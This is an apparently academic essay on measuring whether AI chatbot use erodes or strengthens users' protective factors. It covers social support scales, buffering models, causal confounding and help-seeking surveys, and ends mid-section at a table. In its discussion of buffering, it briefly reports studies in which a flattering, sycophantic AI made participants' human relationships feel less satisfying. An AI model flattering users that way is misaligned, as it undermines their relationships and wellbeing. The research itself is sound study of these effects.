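# Measuring whether AI use strengthens or erodes users' protective factors over time

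## Protective factors and what it would mean for AI to erode them

Protective factors are resources and conditions that lower the chance of a bad outcome, especially among people exposed to risk. Examples include a family that listens, a willingness to see a doctor, and the expectation of having to explain one's conduct to someone whose judgement matters. Psychologists developed the idea in research on children growing up in hardship, and public health agencies use it in suicide prevention. It is now relevant to AI because people bring chatbots many of the problems they once brought to each other. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots to fill gaps in mental health care.

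Nobody yet knows whether that habit leaves people with more or fewer protective factors. Most studies of chatbots and emotional coping examine the conversation itself, such as whether a reply made the user feel better. According to *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), far fewer examine how repeated use affects a person's own coping abilities and relationships with other people.

### Promotive and buffering effects

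Resilience research began around 1970, when investigators studying children at risk of mental illness noticed how differently those children turned out. In *Resilience in Children*, Masten and Barnes (2018) define resilience as the capacity of a system, such as a person, family or economy, to adapt to challenges that threaten its functioning, survival or development. They argue that resilience is not a personality trait and that much of it lies outside the individual, in relationships. If they are right, a technology that changes whom people talk to could change their resilience without changing their personality.

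A promotive factor is a resource that is associated with better outcomes at every level of risk. A protective factor, in the strict sense, helps people under heavy strain more than people under little strain, which is usually called buffering. Masten and Barnes write that good parenting does both, because it helps children generally and helps them most when conditions are threatening. The psychologists Cohen and Wills made a parallel distinction in research on social support, between the main-effect model and the buffering model. *Companion Animals as Buffer against the Impact of Stress on Affect* points out that both models can be true at once.

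Researchers use the term "protective factor" inconsistently. In *Protective Factors for Antisocial Behavior in Youth*, Gubbels, Assink and van der Put (2023) pooled 305 studies and found that 50 of 77 groups of factors were associated with less antisocial behaviour. They called these factors protective, but acknowledged that they had measured what others call promotive effects and that the field has no agreed terms. Their result does not show whether these factors buffer young people against the effects of risk.

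One regression equation holds the whole distinction:

outcome = a + b·risk + c·factor + d·(risk × factor)

Suppose the outcome is a distress score, the risk is the number of serious stressors in the past year, and the protective factor is the number of people someone could turn to.

- **a** is the distress to expect in a person with no stressors and nobody to turn to.
- **b** is the distress that each stressor adds for a person with nobody to turn to.
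- **c** is the difference that one more confidant makes to a person with no stressors. A negative c is a promotive effect.
- **d** is the change in the cost of each stressor for every extra confidant. A negative d is buffering.

In an invented example with a = 10, b = 4, c = −1 and d = −0.5, a person with three confidants scores 7 in a year without stressors, and a person with none scores 10. In a year with four stressors, they score 17 and 26. Having three confidants therefore lowers the score by three points in the year without stressors and by nine in the year with four. If c were zero, losing all three would not change the score until stressors occurred, so a well-being survey taken in quiet months could miss the loss entirely.

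Real data can look much like that last case. *The role of social support in moderating the impact of cumulative trauma* (Hébert, Tremblay-Perreault and Amédée, 2025) surveyed 8,194 Quebec adolescents, counting up to five kinds of trauma and up to four kinds of people who would really listen. The results are odds ratios, which multiply the odds of an outcome, so 1 means no difference. At average support, each further kind of trauma multiplied the odds of having had suicidal thoughts by 1.73. An extra source of support made no clear difference for an adolescent with no trauma (1.04), but the interaction term was 0.91, which means that each kind of trauma multiplied support's odds ratio by 0.91. For an adolescent who had experienced all five kinds, an extra source of support therefore cut the odds by roughly a third. For suicide attempts, the interaction term was 1.00, which indicates no buffering.

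Evidence for buffering differs across populations. Sharma, Mustanski and colleagues (2019), in *Protective Factors Buffer Life Stress and Behavioral Health Outcomes among High-Risk Youth*, studied 576 adolescents in poor neighbourhoods of Mobile, Alabama. Religiosity and neighbourhood cohesion weakened the link between accumulated risk and problems such as depression and anxiety. Stoms, Szücs and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Direct and Moderating Effects of Social Connectedness and Perceived Social Support*, followed 287 depressed adults aged 50 and over for two years on average. Those with wider networks or more perceived support had less suicidal ideation later on, but the expected buffering was not significant. The coefficient d can even be positive, as *Asymmetric reverse buffering patterns of source-specific social support* reports among college students. A study therefore needs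 to test for buffering in each factor and group before trying to measure its erosion, because the effect may not exist there.

### Is a protective factor just a missing risk factor?

Some risk and protective factors look like opposites. CDC's *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide*, from the US public health agency, lists social isolation as a risk and support from partners, friends and family as a protection. It also lists poor access to healthcare as a risk and good access as a protection. Gubbels and colleagues call such factors bipolar and give the example of school achievement, where bad grades are the risky end and good grades the protective end. If isolation and support are also two ends of one scale, a loneliness questionnaire would measure both.

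But some protective factors have no obvious opposite among the risk factors. A person can be free of every listed risk and still lack what the CDC calls reasons for living, such as family, friends or pets. Sharma and colleagues, following the psychiatrist Michael Rutter, treat protective factors as distinct from risks for this reason. For example, adults in a neighbourhood with little violence may still not look out for other people's children. *Dynamic Protective Factors Relevant to Sexual Offending* argues that most protective factors do sit at the opposite end of a scale from a risk factor, but that something must actually be present to protect a person, beyond the absence of risk.

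There is also evidence for the mirror-image view. In *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm*, 13 psychiatric patients who became violent had scored far lower on a scale of protective factors than 85 who did not (13.1 against 21.8). After the researchers adjusted for scores on a risk scale, the gap shrank to 18.6 against 21.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The protective scale therefore added little information beyond the risk scale. With only 13 violent patients, this is weak evidence, but it means that anyone who claims to measure protection separately needs to show that the measure adds something.

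A drop in loneliness when someone uses AI is good news, but it doesn't establish that they have anyone to call in a crisis.

### Level, buffering and use

AI use could change how much of a protective factor a person has, how well it works under strain, or whether the person draws on it when in need. Marta, a hypothetical user, is a bookkeeper with a sister, an old friend and a colleague she trusts. She starts asking an AI assistant about most things, and a year later her employer cuts her hours.

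Suppose that over the year Marta has stopped having lunch with the colleague, because the assistant now answers the questions that used to prompt those lunches, and the friendship has lapsed. When the bad news comes, she calls her sister, and the call helps as much as it ever did. Only the level of her support has changed, falling from three people to two.

Or suppose she has kept all three and calls her sister as she would have before. But after a year of using an assistant that agrees with her at once, her sister's questions irritate her, and she hangs up as upset as when she called. Her support network is as large as before, but it buffers her less against stress.

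Or only her use of the support has changed. She still has all three, and any of them could still calm her down, but she types her worries to the assistant at midnight and calls no one.

The assistant can also strengthen each of these protective factors. It might suggest a choir where she makes a friend, help her work out what she wants from her sister so that the call goes better, or urge her to pick up the phone.

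A questionnaire about how many people Marta can count on would detect only the lapsed friendship, which lowers the value of "factor" in the regression. Help that works less well and help that goes unused would both tend to push d towards zero, and researchers can tell them apart only by asking what she did. Even then, the distinction is not perfectly sharp, because believing help is available can itself be a comfort.

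There are early signs of all three kinds of erosion, but the evidence is uneven in quality. On level, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who gave up AI for a time had more contact with others. On buffering, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that intensive chatbot use may weaken the benefits people normally get from their social networks, though its evidence is correlational. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also bears on buffering. Its five preregistered studies, one lasting three weeks, had 3,075 participants and found that discussing personal dilemmas with a flattering AI changed how participants approached the people close to them. This could plausibly weaken buffering, but a less satisfying conversation can still get someone through a crisis. On use, *The Arc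 of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier reports of people who replaced a therapist with an AI companion or lost the motivation to look for a therapist.

### Displacement, compensation and stimulation

Displacement happens when AI use replaces contact with people or help from them. Researchers raised the same worry about the internet in the 1990s. In its simplest form, the worry is that people will spend time with a machine that they would otherwise have spent with friends. AI can displace contact even when users aren't looking for company. The participants in the deactivation experiment used AI mainly for practical tasks, and a person who can get an answer from software has one less reason to ask a colleague. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) adds that the loss may extend to other people, because when someone turns to a companion chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses the conversation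 too.

On the compensation view, AI supplies something the person was not getting from anyone, so it displaces little. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites studies in which users of AI companions felt less isolated, with the clearest effects among people who had small social networks or marked social anxiety. Feeling less isolated is a real benefit, but it does not show whether the person has gained a resource they could rely on in a crisis.

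Stimulation means that AI use leads users back to other people, through practice, encouragement or a clearer idea of what to say. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a chatbot helped one participant organize their thoughts about a difficult situation, and others became more confident in social situations. The study also found displacement. Some users wanted less human company than before, and some who wanted to return to it found the effort overwhelming compared with talking to a chatbot that was always available.

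These hypotheses make different predictions. If displacement dominates, human contact should fall as AI use rises and recover when AI use stops. If compensation dominates, isolated users should benefit most and human contact should stay roughly the same. If stimulation dominates, people should have more human contact after using AI than before. Each hypothesis may be true of different people, so an average effect near zero could mean that AI has no effect, or that it helps isolated users about as much as it harms well-connected ones. Similarly, *The ReDiKid framework* (Pelclová, d'Haenens and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whether digital technology supports or undermines children's resilience depends on their circumstances, self-regulation and access to protective resources.

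### The causal question

To say that AI eroded Marta's support is to compare two versions of the same year:

effect = (her support after the AI use she had) − (her support on the same date after less or different AI use)

A lasting negative difference is erosion, and a lasting positive one is strengthening. A bad week is neither.

To tell whether AI use strengthens or erodes a protective factor, researchers need to compare the change over time with what would have happened without AI. For example, a group of new graduates' average support score might fall from 60 to 56 in the year they start using AI. Graduates move away and lose touch with friends, so the score might have fallen anyway. AI use strengthened their support by four points if the score would have fallen to 52 without it, and eroded it by four if the score would have stayed at 60. The answer also depends on the comparator, meaning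 what people would have done instead of using AI. An evening with an assistant may seem harmful compared with an evening with friends but harmless compared with an evening of television.

Nobody can observe both versions of Marta's year, so researchers compare her with other people, and confounding can make that comparison misleading. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both AI use and support. A divorce, for example, can end half of a person's friendships and also leave them with long evenings to fill with a chatbot. Research on support faces the same problem. *Implications of Social Support as a Self-Control Resource* notes that people who receive a lot of support tend to have lower self-esteem and more trouble coping. People who are struggling get more support, so this pattern doesn't show that support harms them. Heavy users of AI may likewise be people who were already struggling.

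Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect comes first. Marta might have turned to the assistant because her friends had already drifted away. Causation can also run in both directions. *Different Supports, Different Effects* describes how a lack of support raises the risk of depression, which in turn makes support harder to obtain or notice. The Quebec survey is vulnerable to this problem because it asked adolescents whether they had ever seriously considered suicide, but whom they could count on now. Earlier despair may have affected how they saw the people around them when they took the survey.

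Randomisation deals with both problems by letting chance decide who uses AI. If a coin toss assigns half the volunteers to each group, the groups will have similar numbers of people who are divorced, shy or already lonely, and of people who differ in ways no one thought to measure. The assignment also happens before any later change in support, so that change cannot have caused it. The groups can still differ by chance, though this imbalance shrinks as they grow, and problems can arise after assignment, such as lonely participants dropping out of one group more than the other.

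A trial of this kind shows whether AI use changes a protective factor. Showing that the change matters to the person's life takes separate evidence, because some factors accompany good outcomes without producing them. The CDC likewise warns that its risk factors "may or may not be direct causes". Masten and Barnes regard a randomised trial as the strongest test here too, provided that it shifts the factor, improves the outcome, and shows that the shift led to the improvement. Buffering is even harder to test, because researchers cannot assign people adversity such as a bereavement or a redundancy. They have to wait until enough participants have experienced it, which requires a much larger sample.

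## Measuring social support in people who use AI

In one version of Marta's year, her support fell from three people to two. A researcher who wanted to record that loss would first have to decide what to count, and a questionnaire's label may not show what it measures. In *Loneliness, social isolation and social relationships*, Valtorta, Kanaan and colleagues (2016) sorted 54 instruments from health research by the content of their questions. Researchers had used terms such as "social support" and "social isolation" so loosely that one heart disease study based its "social support" score on an index of social ties.

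Network size is the number of people a user has ties with, and contact frequency is how often the user sees or hears from them. Perceived support is the user's belief that help would be available if needed. Received support is the help the user actually got, such as in the past month. Satisfaction is whether the user feels their relationships are good enough.

How much social contact people have can easily differ from how supported they feel. A person can chat with ten colleagues a day and confide in none of them. Valtorta and colleagues note that in the few studies with both objective and subjective measures, the two were only weakly correlated and had independent effects on health. Contact and perceived support may also change at different speeds. Someone could stop seeing an old friend and still believe two years later that the friend would come if called, so a one-year study of perceived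 support alone might miss the loss.

Loneliness is distinct from social support. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) describes it as a distressing gap between the relationships people want and the ones they think they have. The gap can close because someone makes friends or because they stop wanting any. If a chatbot makes a user want less company, their loneliness can fall even as their social support declines.

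People can also be lonely and well supported at once. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. On one scale, 90% of them were lonely, and on another, 90% had medium to high social support. The two scores had a correlation of −0.34 across nearly all of the sample, so either score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

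### The main questionnaires

Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as either Cronbach's alpha or retest reliability, neither of which indicates whom respondents were thinking of when they answered. Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, reflects how closely people's answers to the scale's items agree. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions.

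The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale mainly measures the size of a person's social network. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they can talk to about private matters, then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more, so the total runs from 0 to 30. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* treats a total below 12 as isolation, because the person then averages fewer than two people per question. *Social networks, health-promoting behaviors, and health-related quality of life in older adults* reports that the scale's alpha was 0.83 when it was developed.

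The scale's weakness for studying erosion is that it records answers in bands. Five friends score the same as eight, so a person could lose three of eight confidants without losing a point. An exact number would be better. Some AI studies also use only part of the scale. *The Rise of AI Companions* kept the two questions about people one can talk to privately and called the sum perceived human social support, although it measured the number of confidants.

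The Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support (MSPSS) has 12 items, four each on family, friends and a "special person". Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I can talk about my problems with my friends" from 1 to 7, so totals range from 12 to 84. *Anxiety, depression, stress, fear and social support during COVID-19 pandemic* gives the original alpha as 0.88 and the retest reliability after two to three months as 0.85, or 0.75 for the friends items.

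The Interpersonal Support Evaluation List (ISEL) also measures perceived support, but it separates kinds of help. According to *The long-term psychological impact of the Evangelos Florakis Naval Base explosion*, its 40 items cover practical aid, someone to talk to, a group to belong to, and how well one compares with others. Many researchers use a 12-item version that omits comparison with others and is scored from 0 to 36. *Assessing the effect of Loving-Kindness Meditation on pain and social well-being* reports its alpha as 0.80 to 0.90 and quotes an item about being sick: "I could easily find someone to help me with my daily chores".

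The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the usual measure of loneliness. Respondents rate how often they have each of 20 feelings on a scale of 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. Its internal consistency (alpha) is 0.89 to 0.94, and *Beyond contextual stressors* gives a retest reliability of 0.73. Shorter versions have eight or three items. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, uses the eight-item version. One item, "I lack companionship", is clearly about loneliness, but "There is no one I can turn to" is close to a reversed ISEL item, and "I am an outgoing person" is closer to a personality trait. When the total changes, it therefore helps to check which items changed.

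### Names, diaries, friends and phones

A name generator is a question that people answer with a list of names. The six-item Social Support Questionnaire, which *The Key Role of Empathy* describes, uses this kind of question. For each kind of help, respondents list up to nine people they can count on, then rate how satisfied they are. Names take longer to collect than ratings, and people forget some. But researchers can compare the list with last year's to see whether the same people are still on it, and can ask whether each name belongs to a human.

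Daily prompts reduce reliance on memory. For example, Marta's phone could ask her every evening for two weeks whom she talked to that day, for how long, and whether anyone helped her. This would record a midnight conversation with the assistant that she would have forgotten by the time of an annual survey. But people miss prompts, often on their worst days, and daily questions about friends might themselves lead Marta to call one. Asking about the past week is a less demanding compromise. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on wellbeing and cognitive functioning* used past-week questions alongside the Lubben scale, counting contacts in person, by telephone and over the internet separately. *Living with AI Companions* instead recorded how much time people spent with others in person. This measure excludes chatbots, but it also excludes phone calls to friends and family.

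Friends and relatives can report on contact too. Marta's sister knows whether their calls have stopped and whether Marta still asks how she is, but not what Marta believes about her. The method also fails for the most isolated people, for whom it matters most, because they have nobody to nominate.

Phones can log calls and messages, and sensors can detect when two people's devices are near each other. These records don't depend on anyone's memory or wish to look sociable. They can help measure what *Managing Perceived Loneliness and Social-Isolation Levels for Older Adults* calls objective isolation, meaning few ties and little contact. But call logs don't show whether a conversation was comforting or a quarrel.

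### Does support protect people?

In *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis* (1985), Cohen and Wills reviewed the early evidence. They found evidence for the buffering model in studies that measured whether people believed they could get the kind of help their troubles called for, and for the main-effect model in studies that measured how integrated people were in a large social network. A researcher who wants to detect a loss of buffering therefore has more reason to use the ISEL or the MSPSS than a count of contacts.

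The best-known evidence on survival is *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (2010), in which Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton pooled 148 studies with more than 300,000 participants. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving the follow-up period. The result varied with the measure here too. The odds ratio was 1.91 for measures that combined several aspects of social integration, 1.35 for perceived support, and 1.22 for received support, though the last could be due to chance.

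None of this evidence is experimental. Illness makes people withdraw, so some of the link must run from poor health to fewer ties, even in studies that adjust for health at the start. A limitation that matters more for AI is that the evidence mostly compares people who have many ties with people who have few. There is much less evidence on what happens to someone whose ties dwindle. *Loneliness and social isolation as risk factors for coronary heart disease* drew on 23 papers, only one of which reported results from measuring relationships more than once.

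### Who is "someone"?

On one item of the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List (ISEL), respondents rate whether, when they need suggestions about a personal problem, "I know someone I can turn to". When psychologists wrote the item, "someone" could only mean a person. A respondent who now takes such problems to an AI assistant could honestly answer "definitely true" without having a person in mind.

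Some questions about social support are more likely than others to be answered with a chatbot in mind. *Religiosity, Emotions and Health* used only the "special person" items of the MSPSS because they measure support without specifying its source, which was an advantage before people could count a chatbot as that source. Items about friends could have the same problem, since one Replika reviewer in Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, calls it "my new friend". The chatbot trial's version of the Lubben scale also has participants include friends "online". A count of supporters could be inflated too, since *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) proposes support groups made up of several AI agents. Items about lunch companions and help with chores are harder to answer with a chatbot in mind.

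The ambiguity offers a second explanation for the lonely but well-supported students in the Replika survey. They may have had friends and felt lonely anyway, or some may have been counting Replika as a source of support. The total score would be the same in both cases. Nine in ten thought of Replika as human-like, and one valued "just having someone to talk to who won't judge me". Maples and colleagues raise the possibility that using Replika had increased perceived support in a small subgroup.

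If respondents count a chatbot as the "someone" in social support items, a study of erosion tends to be biased in AI's favour. As people take up chatbots, they gain a new possible answer to these items, which can hide a loss of human support. (A later section covers measurement invariance, which is whether a scale keeps the same meaning over time.) A trial that gives a chatbot to only one group has a similar flaw, because only that group gains an extra "someone". When regular users give up AI for a month, they lose a "someone", so their scores could drop even if all their friendships are intact.

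Questions about need are ambiguous. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked participants in each of four surveys to rate the statement "I want or need someone to talk to right now." A lower rating could mean that a chatbot had met the need, that a friend had, or that the person wanted less company.

### Should support from AI count?

One view is that support is whatever helps a person feel better and cope. Perceived-support scales have always worked roughly this way. People who fill in the MSPSS don't have to show that their friends are sincere, and Cohen and Wills found buffering where people *believed* help was available. If that belief is enough, a similar belief about a chatbot might be too. Thirty students in the Replika survey wrote, unprompted, that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts cannot establish what would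 have happened otherwise, but it would be strange to record those conversations as no support at all.

In an experiment reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people who exchanged personal disclosures felt closer to a partner whose replies came from an AI than to one whose replies came from a human, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. Participants who knew it was an AI still formed some bond, though a weaker one. This suggests that the words alone can produce closeness, but that its strength also depends on who people believe wrote them.

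The opposing view is that support requires reciprocity, practical aid and a tie that lasts. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) accept that people can find chatbots' responses supportive. But they argue that chatbots make only superficial requests of users, who therefore miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) adds that people who care for each other are concerned for the other's well-being for its own sake, whereas an AI's apparent concern depends on what other humans chose to program.

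Ta and colleagues examined 1,854 Replika reviews from 2018 and 2019 that mentioned some kind of support. Companionship came up in 77% and emotional support in 45%, but practical help did not emerge as a theme. AI assistants can now fill part of that gap by completing forms and ordering groceries, but they still can't sit with someone in a hospital waiting room. Ties to an AI can also end abruptly. *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed access to earlier models, which distressed many users. Friendships end too, but a company can withdraw a model from all its users on the same day.

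The stricter view is too narrow as a definition of support. Most people would say that a crisis-line volunteer supports a caller, even though the volunteer wants nothing back and will never speak to them again. But the view is right that the older findings are about human support. The people in the mortality studies had supporters who could notice that they looked ill, drive them to a doctor or nag them about smoking. If chatbots helped to produce a high score, we cannot assume that it predicts survival as it did before. Researchers have long studied pets as buffers against stress without counting them in Lubben scores, and AI support could be treated the same way until there is evidence of what it protects against.

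### Asking about people and AI separately

Researchers can avoid prejudging the dispute by naming the source of support in each question. For example, *Spiritual Well-Being, Perceived Social Support, and Death Anxiety Among Primigravid Women* told pregnant women to think of their husbands when they answered the "special person" items. In one study within *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation about one of their own problems. Some rated a conversation with a person they had named, and others rated a conversation with an AI chatbot.

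Suppose Marta rates four items from 0 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true) in January and again a year later. Each item has one version about a person, one about an AI, and one about "someone". For the "someone" version, she thinks of whichever source is better.

| If I needed it, I could get... | from a person | from an AI | from "someone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a chance to talk over a problem | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
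| good advice | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| comfort when upset | 2 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| help with chores when ill | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| **Total** | **9 → 5** | **3 → 7** | **9 → 9** |

Marta's score on the usual wording did not change. The separate versions show that her support from people fell by almost half while her support from AI more than doubled. People can still disagree about whether AI support counts, and so about whether she has held steady or lost a great deal, but they now disagree about the same facts. Adding the first two columns would hide the change again, because the sum is 12 in both years.

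Several recent studies measure support from AI separately from support from people. Wang-Sun and colleagues developed a 26-item AI-Support Scale with an alpha of 0.93 and gave it to 1,090 people in China, along with questions about support from people. The 378 respondents who got the most emotional support and companionship from AI reported the least support from people, averaging 1.76 against 3.58 among those who got the least from AI. A score combining both sources would have hidden much of that contrast. Because respondents were surveyed only once, we can't tell whether the low support from people or the high support from AI came first. The respondents who got the most from AI also reported the least need for support, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that lonely people turn to AI as a substitute.

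Hu followed 1,200 Chinese students over a semester and measured support from AI three times, but support from people only at the start. The study therefore can't show whether support from people fell as support from AI rose. To detect erosion, researchers have to repeat the questions about support from people in every survey.

Following each column over time is safer than comparing columns with each other. To adapt an existing scale for AI, Hu changed "People online show concern for me" to "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". The new item asks how the student feels, whereas the original asks what other people do, so equal scores may not mean equal support. Measures of reliance on AI can't replace measures of support from it. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) used the MSPSS alongside a scale of dependence on chatbots, but that scale covers information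 and everyday decisions as well as emotional support, and a person can depend on AI for facts without getting any comfort from it.

Asking everything twice makes a survey longer, and the paired questions may prompt comparisons that people wouldn't otherwise make. Researchers can limit these problems by asking the original "someone" items first, which keeps them comparable with older studies, and then asking respondents who or what they had in mind.

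## Measuring help-seeking when AI is one of the places people turn

Help-seeking means turning to another person or a service with a problem. Marta could have three people who would gladly help her and still not call any of them. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, argues that turning to an AI is also help-seeking, though not all forms of help-seeking work equally well. That fairly describes what those people were doing, but researchers need to record help from AI and help from people separately, as with social support.

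### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

An attitude is a view about whether seeking help is worthwhile. An intention is a person's estimate of how likely they are to seek it, and behaviour is what they then do. Marta may think therapy is sensible, expect to see a therapist if things get bad, and never book an appointment. Researchers also distinguish professional help from informal help, which comes from partners, friends and family. AI could increase one and reduce the other, for example if Marta talks to an assistant instead of calling her sister, but the assistant persuades her to see a doctor.

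The short form of the Attitudes Toward Seeking Professional Psychological Help scale has ten statements, which respondents rate from 0 (disagree) to 3 (agree). After the researcher reverses the scores on the five negative statements, totals run from 0 to 30, and higher scores mean a more favourable view. Fischer and Farina, who shortened the scale from 29 items in 1995, reported an alpha of 0.84, a retest reliability of 0.80 over a month and a correlation of 0.87 with the long version. The scale covers only professional help, so someone who has stopped confiding in friends could still score 30.

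The General Help-Seeking Questionnaire measures intentions to seek help. Respondents rate how likely they would be to turn to each listed source for a personal or emotional problem, usually from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). *Effectiveness of a Brief Digitized Contact-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health Stigma* describes the questionnaire as reliable and valid in young adults, and averages the ratings into a formal score (professionals, helplines, doctors, teachers) and an informal one (partners, friends, relatives). Alpha was about 0.80 for the formal score but only 0.51 to 0.55 for the informal one. Alpha can be low even when people answer carefully, because those who tell their partner everything may see no reason to tell their parents as well, so the ratings don't rise and fall together. Averaging such ratings can hide a move from one source to another, which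 is a good reason to report each source separately.

The Actual Help-Seeking Questionnaire uses a similar list but asks about behaviour. It typically asks whom the respondent went to for help in the past two weeks and with what kind of problem. Few people see a therapist in a two-week period, so a study of professional help needs a large sample or repeated surveys. A respondent who consulted nobody may also have had no problem that called for help.

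Intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that interventions which shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) shifted behaviour by only 0.36. Those experiments covered many kinds of behaviour, not help-seeking in particular. AI might also affect whether people act on their intentions without changing the intentions themselves. Marta's intention to call her sister could stay at 6 out of 7 all year while she turns to the assistant first every time.

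### Adding AI to the list

The simplest change is to add AI as one more source of help. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, did this with 58 people who had clinically significant depression or anxiety. For suicidal thoughts, participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. Their intention to use a chatbot was mostly unrelated to their intention to seek help from people. After the researchers adjusted for general readiness to seek help, participants more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to turn to a partner, but less inclined to turn to friends. This pattern is tentative because it comes from a single survey of a small sample, and larger studies should check it.

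An average help-seeking score should not include AI. Suppose a respondent rates their willingness to seek help from five human sources at 4 on average. A year later, that average has fallen to 3.5, and the respondent rates a newly added AI item at 7. The average across all six sources is about 4.1, so willingness to seek help appears to have risen even though willingness to approach people fell. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a study of Saudi women, avoids this problem. It lists AI alongside family, friends, specialists and general practitioners, but bases its professional score only on specialists and general practitioners.

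Attitudes toward AI and human professionals can be compared in the same way. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, had US adults rate both on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful. For a mental health concern, professionals scored about 1.7 points higher on a seven-point scale. Heavy users of AI rated the two almost equally. Heavy use may improve people's opinion of AI, or people who already thought well of it may use it more.

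### How many people take their problems to AI?

In February and March 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) found that the share was 19.2% in a later survey of US adolescents and young adults. Of those users, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63% had told nobody they had asked for it.

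Figures for adults vary more. Ueda and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from an online panel in October 2025 and found that 35% used AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites another US survey of about the same size, in which 24% had used AI for such concerns at all. For people with a past or present mental health condition, the paper cites 49% in a US sample of 499 and 38% in a Dutch sample of 771. These studies drew on different populations and asked different questions, so the figures cannot show a trend.

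The form of the question affects the results even within one survey. Ueda and colleagues also let respondents name up to three sources they usually turn to. Nearly 60% named family and 58% named friends. (The abstract presents these as first choices, but they add up to more than 100% of respondents.) Only 343 people named generative AI tools and 111 named mental health chatbots, together at most a quarter of the sample, although more than a third used AI every week. Many people evidently use AI without thinking of it as somewhere they go for help, and a study that asks only about usual sources would miss them.

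### Order of contact

Someone who asks an AI and then sees a doctor has sought help differently from someone who asks only the AI, but both tick "AI" on a checklist. Researchers therefore need to ask whom the person turned to about a particular problem, in what order, and when. Someone might also use AI on Tuesday to think over Monday's therapy session, in which case AI has not replaced the therapist.

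Psychiatrists have seen several of these sequences. Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, collected written accounts from South Korean psychiatrists in late 2025. One patient came to the clinic on an AI's advice, and another, who was suicidal, got a crisis line number from a chatbot and then reached services. A third lost trust in a psychiatrist whose diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's. The accounts show that each sequence happens but not how often, and psychiatrists don't see people who ask an AI and never come in for care.

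What an AI suggests may affect whether users go on to seek help from other people. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Participants had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted if the AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer. Suggestions of professional or crisis support, which 89% had received, had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The first result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect which participants had someone to contact, since an AI is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned one.

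Experiments can come closer to showing cause and effect. One trial tracked whether people preferred AI or close others as advisers. Experiments can also observe whether people ask others for help after they lose access to AI.

### The denominator problem

A drop in how often people seek help from each other may not indicate erosion, because the count also depends on how many problems they still have. Suppose a group of people has 100 minor problems in a year, such as a rude email from a manager, and 10 serious ones, such as a depression that stops someone working. Before AI, they took all 110 to another person. If they now settle 40 of the minor ones with an AI assistant, contacts fall by more than a third, to 70, but they still take every serious problem to another person.

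The same fall can also come about in worse ways:

| | Before AI | AI settles minor problems only | AI also absorbs serious problems | AI delays serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor problems taken to a person | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 63 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Serious problems taken to a person | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total contacts | 110 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Typical wait with a serious problem | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks, for those who went | 10 weeks |

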